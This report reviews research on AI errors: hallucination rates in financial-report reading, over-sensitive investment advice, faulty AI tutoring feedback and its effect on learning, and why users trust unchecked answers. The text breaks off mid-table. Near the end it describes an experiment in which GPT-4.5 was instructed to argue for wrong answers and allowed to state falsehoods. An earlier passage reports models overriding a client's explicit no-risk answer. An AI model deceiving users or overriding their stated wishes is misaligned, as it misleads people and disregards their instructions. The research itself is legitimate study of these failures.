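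The follow-up, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), expanded the test to 20 models, 495 reports and 2,967 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated least, at 0.08%, compared with 2.8% for people and 13.0% for Mistral 3, the highest rate of any model. Models that hallucinated less were not necessarily more accurate, as Mistral 3 ranked fifth for accuracy and Gemini 2.5 Pro thirteenth.

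The best models score higher than people at reading annual reports, but the comparison is unfair to the people because the models' percentages leave out every question for which the software failed to find the right part of the report. The human percentage, as Spörer points out, includes all the annotators' errors, whatever the cause.

Finding the right part of a report is the difficult step. Some reports run to more than 700 pages. The software cuts each report into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens, compares them with the question, and gives the model the five closest matches. An average report in the collection has about 168,000 tokens, so the model receives roughly 3% of it. For 575 of the 2,967 questions, the five passages did not contain enough information for a full answer. The models averaged 77.9% when the passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they were not.

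Adding those 575 questions back lowers Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy over the whole test to about 74%, nine points below the human figure, because it got only between 12% and 13% of them right. But the people had the advantage of working full-time for several weeks with no deadline, and they were told to double-check every answer. Spörer treats their score as the best that analysts could be expected to achieve, so a hurried analyst might well do worse than the software.

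Across all 20 models, 35% of answers failed. Missing or partial passages accounted for 48.9% of these failures, down from two-thirds in the first round, and misunderstanding accounted for 44.7%. Hallucinations made up 9.1% of failures, or about 3.2% of all answers. The shares add up to more than 100% because an answer can involve both misunderstanding and hallucination. Better searching would therefore prevent more failures than any reduction in hallucinations. However, the university reports that a more elaborate search method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate by 6.1 points while adding only 2.1 points of accuracy.

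Some questions were still too hard for nearly every model. Only two of the 20 gave the right revenue growth for Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender whose report spreads its figures over several tables with different conventions for the financial year. Six models, including the leading models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, made up plausible growth rates. By contrast, all 20 correctly gave Toyota's legal form, which the company's report states plainly.

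Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate fell from 3.2% in the first round to 0.08% in the second, although the model was nominally the same. Its accuracy also fell, from 91.6% to 76.6%. Between the rounds, Spörer had reworded the questions and tightened the marking. Under the new instructions, if the model takes a number from the report but assigns it to the wrong year, the answer counts as an error and not as a hallucination. The definition used here would count it as a hallucination, because the report contradicts the answer. The new rates are therefore too low to compare with those from other tests, and anyone quoting a hallucination rate should also say what the grader counted.

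A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded 16 of the 20 models, including itself, and ranked first. Spörer had other models regrade a sample of 100 answers, and they agreed with the original grades 89% to 94% of the time. This agreement is reassuring about the overall results but less so about small differences between models near the top.

### Why the two tests give such different pictures

Much of the contradiction between headlines about AI and money arises because their figures measure different things. Some headlines report that AI is wrong about money 57% of the time, and others that it reads accounts better than a human analyst.

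| | Saturn, September 2026 | Spörer, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Personal finance, from general knowledge to scenarios with several tax rules | Six standard questions about each annual report |
| To pass, an answer needs | Every required figure, rule, warning and deadline | The main content; for key figures, all headline figures and at least 60% of the full list |
| Average failure rate | 57% | 35%, including failed searches |
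| Best model's failure rate | 39% | About 26%, including failed searches |
| Invented material, share of all answers | About 3.5% (fabricated rules only) | About 3.2% (misread figures not counted) |

The remaining gap is probably because Spörer marks more leniently and asks questions whose answers are easier to find. A company's revenue for 2022 is a single number on a page, and the software tries to give the model that page. A saver's question may depend on her age, her income and three tax rules, none of which she knows to mention. The model has to work out which rules apply before it can look anything up.

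The two rates of invented material are close, but partly by coincidence, since one measures made-up rules and the other measures claims that the supplied passages do not support. A more informative similarity is that the largest group of failures in both tests involves missing information, which either the model left out or the search never found. Most wrong answers about money are therefore likely to be incomplete, which makes them hard for users to spot, because an answer that omits a deadline does not look odd.

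Maria's pension tool would have to search the provider's handbook, as Spörer's software searches an annual report, and then apply what it found to her circumstances. Neither test measures how well a tool does both, and neither compares the tool with the provider's call centre, which she might have asked instead.

Both tests also predate some current models. General factual recall has improved since then, so the newest models would probably do better on Saturn's questions, but recall is only part of the difficulty. An October 2026 study includes the newer GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it measures whether advice is stable, not whether it is accurate.

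### Advice that contains no false statement

Tests for hallucination will not detect unsuitable advice. "Put 40% of your savings in shares" contains no factual claim to check, but following it can do considerable harm to someone who will need the money next year.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, looked for advice that only appears to be personal. They created 1,000 fictional clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently of one another. Four GPT models then divided each client's money among 20 investment products. Finally, Ross and Lo trained simple statistical models to predict these portfolios from the clients' characteristics, which showed how much each characteristic counted. They summarised the result as

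$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2 ,$$

where $s_j$ is the share of the predictive weight that falls on characteristic $j$. The measure is 1 if a single characteristic decides everything, and $1/k$ if $k$ characteristics count equally.

In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried between 57% and 88% of the weight given to client characteristics. Age and investment timeline carried far less, and income barely counted. For the share of the portfolio that GPT-4o put in equities, the concentration measure was 0.78, and a single characteristic with 88% of the weight would be enough to produce 0.77. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four models, spread the weight more evenly. Web search made the portfolios more diversified, but with three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

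Ross and Lo accept that no single portfolio is right for a given client and that good advisers would disagree, but they argue that one reply on a form should not come close to determining the choice. The legal standards for investment advice require an adviser to consider the client's whole situation. If a model mentions a client's age and debts in its explanation but would choose the same portfolio regardless of them, it only appears to have considered them.

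Other studies suggest that models give too little weight to some facts about the user and too much to others. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that AI generally encourages people to save more, diversify and take less risk as they age, which is sound advice. But the advice often fails to adjust properly when someone loses their job, and it varies with how the user writes the question, in ways linked to gender and financial literacy. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Inconsistent and Biased Financial Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots whose recommendations varied significantly with the user's race or gender. That description is an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, so it is weaker evidence than the study itself.

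Relying so heavily on stated risk tolerance is more worrying because people's answers change. A US survey asked 3,712 households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four answers to choose from, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, gave seven models the details of 800 households from this survey, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and changed nothing else.

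The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Among households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Asking the same question twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random variation in the models' wording explains little of the difference. If Maria had £20,000 in savings and chose the adjacent answer, the amount the models recommended she hold in stocks would typically change by £3,900 to £5,700, even though both versions of the advice could consist entirely of true statements.

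Some movement is reasonable, because a client who has become more cautious should get more cautious advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as a mixture of the client's real attitude and noise. A careful adviser would then act on only a fraction $\lambda$ of any difference between the client's answer and what the client's other details predict:

$$\lambda = \frac{\rho - R^2}{1 - R^2} .$$

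Here $\rho$, the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions, was 0.47, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in answers that facts such as age and wealth already predict, was 0.21. This gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.33, so a change of one level in the answer should shift the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as it should have.

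The standard depends on treating the changed answers as noise, but the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys, and some people surely did become more cautious. Bakshi and colleagues repeated the test with 171 people who had rated their willingness to take risk twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between, and the advice changed by a similar amount. The size of the overreaction is less certain. If the answers were much more reliable than the surveys suggest, with a $\rho$ of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would no longer clearly overreact, though the other six models still would.

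The newest models also show the pattern that Ross and Lo found in older ones. When clients rated their willingness to take risk at 0 out of 10, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of 100 households, whatever their age or wealth. Advice shifted most for households under 40, by about 20 points on average, twice as much as for those aged 60 and over. This was partly because younger people changed their answers more often.

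None of this shows that a human adviser would do better, and Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that one would. They cite research in which human advisers gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. Such advice is very stable, but it may be no more suitable than the AI's.

Telling the models that the risk answer was unreliable made most of them give more stable advice, but clients who had said they would take no financial risk now got a recommendation of 22% in stocks instead of 4%. If a client meant that answer, the models had overridden a clear instruction. Asking the client a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, an answer ticked by mistake moved the advice by 33.5 points when the models advised at once, and by 1.9 points when they first heard the client's reply to one question. If the client confirmed the change, the advice still followed it. However, the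 researchers supplied both the question and an unambiguous reply, and a real client may be less sure which answer she meant.

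## Wrong answers in education: how often, and what they do to learning

A wrong answer about money does harm when somebody acts on it, but a wrong answer about schoolwork can harm a student twice. A student who copies a false date into his homework loses a mark, and if he also remembers the date, he takes the error into an exam where he has no chatbot. Studies of AI in education can get very different results depending on whether they measure how well students do while using the tool or what they know afterwards.

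### Error rates in coursework

Early chatbots were poor at mathematics. In 2024 The Hechinger Report described a test in which Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari, of the University of California, Berkeley, asked ChatGPT to show how it would solve algebra and statistics problems. Its methods and answers were wrong about a third of the time. The researchers' techniques for reducing errors still left an error rate of 13% in statistics.

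Commenting on students' work is an easier task for an AI tool, because the teacher can supply the correct solutions. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied 70 students in an introductory statistics course at the University of Munich who took an online mock exam of 38 exercises. For each exercise, the platform sent GPT-4 the question, the student's answer, the correct solution and the marking scheme, and GPT-4 wrote a comment for the student. One of the researchers, who also marks the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the flagged ones. They found at least one error in 167 comments, or 7%. Each student received about 34 comments, of which two or three on average contained an error.

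Students who got an exercise wrong needed the explanation most, but they were also more likely to receive a faulty one. About 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of comments on right answers.

Two exercises accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In one, the exam had introduced a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the figures from the old one. Almost half the class received this same mistake. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had any children, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. Herklotz and colleagues counted fewer than five hallucinations, including a comment that added birds and fish to a table of cat and dog owners. By this report's definition, the comments based on the wrong table are also hallucinations.

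Students who ask a general chatbot for help usually have no solution to give it. For *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 multiple-choice questions for a university course on visual data analysis, a subject chosen because training data probably cover it thinly. Each question had four options, and the number of correct ones varied. Averaged over 12 ways of wording the request, GPT-5.2 judged 91% of the options correctly but got only 71% of the questions completely right. As with Saturn's all-or-nothing marking, one misjudged option makes the whole question wrong, so small error rates compound ($0.91^4$ is about 0.69).

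When the researchers added the relevant lecture slides, GPT-5.2's share of completely right answers rose from about 58% to 85%. Two small open models did worse with the slides. Mistral 7B's share, for example, fell from about 29% to 23%. A school that runs a small model on its own computers therefore can't assume that giving the model course material will help.

Asking the same question again may not reveal an error either. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard tests of basic physics concepts, 100 times each. It was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two of the 20 mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times. GPT-5.1 may make fewer errors in ordinary use, because in this study it had to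 read everything from an image and could reply only with a letter.

How much an AI tool's errors matter also depends on who would otherwise have answered the student. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) compares answers to 170 real student questions from a Python course. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 by how well it covered the main points of a careful answer written by an expert. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than the course staff, who had written their answers under time pressure. In a separate check, the scoring model gave exactly the same score as a human expert only 55% of the time, but was within one point 92% of the time.

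Van Mullem and colleagues still want a teacher to review each answer before a student sees it. They worry that if a school's tool gives false answers, students will lose trust in it and turn to general chatbots, which are more likely to give them complete solutions.

The same model's error rate also varies by subject. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, gave university students GPT-4o for an assignment in either Python or game theory. Its answers were close to perfect in Python, but in game theory it made enough mistakes for some students to find and correct them. The newest models would surely make fewer mistakes than the models in these studies, at least on introductory courses. How the remaining errors affect learning depends on what students do with them.

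### Errors that students can see and errors they can't

Herklotz and colleagues group the errors in their mock exam by how they would likely affect students. Some are easy to spot. In ten comments, GPT-4 told students who had correctly interpreted a figure as 0.3021 euros that the right answer was 30 cents. Most students would see that these are practically the same and be annoyed, but an unsure student might start to doubt a correct answer.

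Other errors are hard to spot because the explanation is convincing. Eight comments confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (such as small, medium and large), with nominal ones, whose categories have none. Most of the class were in their first term and would have had little reason to question this. Herklotz and colleagues expect hidden errors to do more lasting harm, but they did not test what the students learned. In a survey, 93% of those who had used the platform rated its comments useful. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because students can't mark a comment down for an error they missed.

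Telling a student that a wrong answer is right may be the hardest error to notice because, unlike marking a correct answer wrong, it gives the student no reason to look again. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Li and others that found this kind of mistaken feedback particularly harmful.

*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of how computer science students respond to human and AI tutors, describes an AI tutor that accepted a student's wrong description of some code. The student said the code removed everything except strings (pieces of text), when it actually removed the strings. The student realised this only when the tutor showed model answers, and then called the mistake "expected". Participants usually explained away or played down their tutors' mistakes, so even a student who notices an error may not complain about it.

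Students can find plausible errors when they are asked to look for them. Deutsch and Oca gave 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students accepted the wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time and rejected the right ones 21.1% of the time. This is evidence against the premise that users cannot tell which answers are false. However, these students had taken or were taking a relevant course, their only task was to judge the solutions, and they saw only two false ones. Those who used AI more often were worse at judging.

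### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

People do much worse while learning a subject that is new to them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were learning. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot as much as they liked, along with an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it, so participants had more reason to look for errors than most students doing homework.

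Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News release from the university where Li works. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it. But if most had noticed and ignored the false information, their practice scores would not have fallen so far. The study was quasi-experimental, so without full random assignment, the groups may have differed in other ways. Such differences could have affected the size of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more.

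Non-native English speakers and participants with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Practice accuracy dropped more among women and participants who knew less about statistics beforehand.

Li and colleagues found several reasons why people did not check the chatbot's answers. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works poorly for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and its confident tone encouraged them to think so. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Li suggests that teachers might keep such tools out of the first lessons on a topic and introduce them when students know the basics and are revising for a test.

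The large drop in accuracy concerns problems on which the chatbot misled people. Suppose a tool is wrong on 7% of the topics in a course, a figure borrowed from the error rate in the Munich exam. If accuracy fell by 35 points on those topics and stayed the same on the rest, average practice accuracy would fall by only about 2.5 points. A teacher looking at class averages would probably not notice, even though most students would be getting the affected topics wrong.

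### Mathematics feedback that was always wrong

Another 2025 experiment, *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues), seems to show the opposite. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which worked on 12 mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. The second group's feedback contained hallucinated errors in half of the messages, and the third group's in all of them. The fourth group received no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured learning as the improvement in scores.

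Learners with accurate feedback improved significantly more than those with no feedback, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors. This last group also spent more time on the problems and was more confused than the group with no feedback. Learners who received more errors judged the feedback less accurate, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising faulty feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the mistakes, spent longer on the feedback and perhaps thought harder about it.

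This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The extra time alone might have produced the improvement. A message with an error may also contain several correct steps, so "100% wrong" feedback could still have included a lot of useful mathematics.

Steinbach and colleagues report significant improvement for the groups whose feedback was always accurate or always wrong, but not for the group whose feedback was wrong half the time. Each group had only about 63 people, so this doesn't prove that occasional errors are worse than constant ones. But it does make it risky to conclude from the always-wrong group's improvement that hallucinations are harmless.

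Learners' opinions of the feedback don't help to settle the matter, because the published abstract contradicts itself about them. It reports both that the always-wrong group found its feedback more useful than the other two groups did and that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The results disagree partly because the experiments made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate one, while Steinbach and colleagues got their main result by comparing faulty feedback with none. Faulty help could be worse than accurate help but still better than no help. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a drop as large as the one in the statistics experiment should have left the always-wrong group with little improvement.

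The learners in the mathematics experiment also seem to have noticed more of the errors. They rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors, whereas the statistics learners reported few. Someone who doubts a step in a calculation can redo it, but a beginner who reads a false statement about a statistical concept first needs a reason to doubt it and then has to look it up elsewhere.

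When a tool is always wrong, learners can also start to suspect each new message after three or four bad ones. They get no such warning from a tool that is usually right, as the tools students use are, at least on introductory material. In this respect, Li and colleagues' experiment is probably the better guide to practice.

The trial by Yi and colleagues gives some indirect support for the idea that people check a reliable tool less. In game theory, where GPT-4o made mistakes, 47 of the 158 students with access to it (30%) mainly copied its answers. In Python, where it was nearly always right, 28 of 54 (52%) did so. The students and courses were different, so accuracy may not be the reason for the gap.

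The tasks also differed. Learners normally get feedback after they have tried a problem and have an answer to compare it with, but the statistics learners could ask the chatbot before they had formed a view of their own.

Research on worked examples also suggests that the effect of an error on learning depends partly on what learners are asked to do with it. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites studies in which students who examined and corrected wrong solutions understood a topic more deeply than students who saw only correct ones. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) applies this idea in a programming tutor that, in one mode, deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to review. In both cases the student's task is to find the error, whereas Daniel, reading a false account of a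 strike, has no idea that there is anything to correct.

Students' scores may also move towards those of the tool they use. Stamatakis and colleagues tested this by giving students a short test twice, the second time with GPT-4o's answers and explanations, some of which were wrong. In visual data analysis, GPT-4o scored 90%, and 11 students rose from 81% to 85% with its help. In computer vision, it scored 84%, and nine students went from 95% without it to 94% with it. The groups were very small, and the researchers' preferred statistical test found no significant effects, so this is weak evidence.

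Finally, the two experiments measured learning at different moments. In the statistics experiment, people did the practice problems with the chatbot available, so anyone who relied on a false statement would get the problem wrong, whether or not they would have remembered the statement the next day. Steinbach and colleagues tested people after each lesson, which is closer to a measure of learning, but the test repeated the questions from the earlier one. Neither experiment measured what people remembered weeks later. A more decisive experiment would use a tool that makes rare, convincing errors and test learners a week later without it.

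### A supervised tutor in UK classrooms

Schools can also have a person check the tool's messages before students see them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of this approach with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching, and Eedi runs an online mathematics platform with human tutors. Google and Eedi both have an interest in a good result.

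When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM. A human tutor could approve, edit or replace every message LearnLM drafted. LearnLM had the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it, and instructions to ask questions that would lead the student to find the mistake.

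| What the student then got right | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| At least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered that question without any help on the new topic. Supervised LearnLM did 10 points better than written hints, and the researchers are almost certain that this advantage is real. Its advantage over human tutors was 5.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial therefore suggests that the supervised tool was about as good as a human tutor, and possibly better.

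The supervisors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages, but rarely to correct a false statement. The most common reason, behind 44.3% of the changes, was that LearnLM kept asking questions after students had become frustrated or had already understood. Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted the tone. Many edits were very small, such as deleting an emoji.

When the tutors later reviewed the messages they had changed, they found five factual errors, which the LearnLM Team reports as 0.1% of all drafts. This is a minimum, because the review left out the messages tutors had approved unchanged, where they could have missed errors.

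Even allowing for missed errors, the rate is far below the 7% in the Munich exam, although both models had the solutions. LearnLM was newer, and Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might mislead a beginner as an error. Teaching style probably matters too. A tutor that mostly asks questions, such as "What made you choose that answer?", makes fewer claims than one that explains, so it has fewer chances to hallucinate.

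The trial doesn't show how well LearnLM would work alone. Five factual errors would probably have made little difference to the results, but the supervisors also kept frustrated students from giving up. Without the supervisors, the students might have learned less. Each tutor could support several students at once, though, and in a survey 82.4% of the tutors chose this as LearnLM's most useful feature.

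### How correct answers can also harm learning

Even a tool that never made a mistake could harm learning if students let it do their thinking. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in autumn 2023, according to The Hechinger Report's account of a 2024 draft of the paper. Teachers first went over a topic with the whole class. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to practise with ChatGPT, with a version of it that gave hints but not answers, or without any technology.

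Students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those working alone but scored 17% lower on the test that followed. Students with the version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than those who worked alone. Both groups misjudged their own learning, as the ChatGPT users did not think they had learned less and the students given hints believed they had done better on the test.

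The researchers think that students used ChatGPT as a crutch, because many asked it for the answer. However, ChatGPT answered only half of the problems correctly. It made arithmetic mistakes in 8% of cases and used a wrong method in 42%, so some students may have scored lower on the test because they had learned a wrong method. Comparing ChatGPT with the hint-giving version does not show whether this happened, because the hint-giving version both withheld the answers and had correct solutions supplied by the researchers.

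The hint-giving version does show that accurate help can greatly improve practice scores without improving learning. A teacher who saw only those scores would have thought these students were far ahead.

Yi and colleagues' Python course comes closer to isolating the effect of correct answers, because GPT-4o made hardly any mistakes there. Students who mainly copied its answers did little better in the exam, where they couldn't use it, than students who had never had access to it. Those who tried each problem first, or checked the answers against their own reasoning, tended to score higher. But the students chose how to work, and those who knew more beforehand were more likely to try first or check, so some of the difference in scores reflects what they already knew.

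Students with less prior knowledge appear to face more risk from both kinds of harm. In the statistics experiment, false answers reduced their practice scores the most, and in Yi and colleagues' trial, these students were more likely to copy answers or not use the AI at all. This is a problem for the hope that AI tutors will help weaker students catch up.

The UK tutor avoided much of this risk by design. Students had to attempt a question before getting help, and LearnLM was instructed to ask questions and let the student find the mistake. That may be one reason its students did well on the next topic while the Turkish students with hints gained nothing, although the two trials differed in many other ways.

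The two harms need different remedies. Better models will give fewer false answers, but they won't stop students from copying, and could encourage it if people check reliable tools less. Making students more cautious is not enough either, because those who stop using a chatbot still have to learn the material some other way. In a follow-up experiment, Li, Song and colleagues (2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed.

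Studies in ordinary courses have also had mixed results. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In one, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their classes, and their students became less engaged and got lower grades. In the other, middle-school students in Arizona who regularly practised mathematics with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all. However, the regular users may simply have been more motivated.

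Researchers can't tell from a change in grades alone whether false answers, copied answers or something else caused it. To find out, they would have to record a tool's errors, observe how students use its answers and test what the students know later, all in the same trial. Many studies omit the last step. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) classified 88 studies of AI tutors and placed only 34 in its outcomes category.

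## Why people believe an answer they have not checked

Deutsch and Oca's engineering students caught nearly all the false solutions when their only task was to look for mistakes. People who ask a chatbot a question mostly want the answer, and they may believe a false one because of its wording, the explanation or sources that come with it, its agreement with what they already think, the effort of checking, or never having found out that earlier answers were wrong. Researchers have tested each of these possible causes, mostly with general-knowledge questions and puzzles.

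### Confident wording and length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, and usually included an explanation. The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers.

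To see how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, take one of each at random and ask which gets the higher confidence:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{confidence in the right answer} > \text{confidence in the wrong one}).$$

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it never reached the reader.

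People also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, partly because of the study's design. The researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone used to a better chatbot would have expected more.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers were more confident when the wording was more certain. They also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and the least in a bare answer of about nine words. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations (0.54) than with the bare answers (0.57).

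Because readers respond sensibly when a model expresses doubt, Steyvers and colleagues looked at what happens when the wording matches the model's real confidence. They did this after collecting the data, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, readers' estimates of the model's accuracy were more realistic, and they were better at picking out wrong answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. When people overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Doubting an answer helps only if the reader can find a better one, and these participants had no other source to consult.

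Fluency is the most popular explanation for why people believe wrong answers, and the hardest to isolate. Neither of these experiments compared the same answer in fluent and clumsy prose, so they support only the narrower claim that confident wording and greater length make people more likely to believe an answer, whether or not it is true.

### Explanations and contradictions

An explanation should help readers judge an answer, because they can check its reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people and a fictional assistant called Theta. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered half of them correctly. Each reply included an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

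| Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, so people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones when the answers appeared on their own. This makes the agreement levels unusual, and the differences between rows are more informative. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, people rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

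Explanations also made people less likely to ask more. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% wrote a follow-up question, but only 28% did when it included one. These figures fit Blanchard and colleagues' suggestion that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is just under half. People agreed with those three answers 69.7% of the time and with the other nine 83.3% of the time. So contradictions do put some people off, but most still accepted the answer. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, and because there were only three, other features of those questions may account for part of the gap.

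Tools may still have good reason to explain their answers. Compared with sources alone, adding an explanation made people 6.5 points more accurate when Theta was right and 8.7 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, if a tool is right more than about 57% of the time, adding explanations would help users get more answers right overall, but users would also believe more of its errors.

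### Sources that few people open

In the same experiment, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation and by 6 when there was one. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people probably click more, so opening a source may help less than this gap suggests.

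Other experiments find that citations raise trust even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Some saw no citations, some one and some five. For part of the group, the citations were random links from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

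In that experiment, people could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or just under 10%. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust, because people are more likely to check an answer they already doubt.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults AI-written search answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend. The effect was the same whether the links were valid, broken or hallucinated, and it was larger among people without a college degree. Participants who trusted the answers more also spent less time on them.

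These findings seem to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result, but the experiments used different links and measures. Theta's links were all real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one had a fair chance of finding the mistake. The other two experiments included useless links and asked how much people trusted the answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether people went along with it. However, the links also made people more confident in their final choice on the questions Theta got wrong (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9 for people who saw the answer alone).

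A source therefore helps the minority who open it and reassures many of the rest. A fabricated reference like Daniel's offers the same reassurance, even though the source does not exist.

### Five pieces of advice, with and without feedback

People might learn to distrust a bad tool if they found out how often it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

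In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the share of participants who then switched to its answer.

| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback after each question | Adviser previously always right | Half right | Always wrong |
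|---|---|---|---|---|
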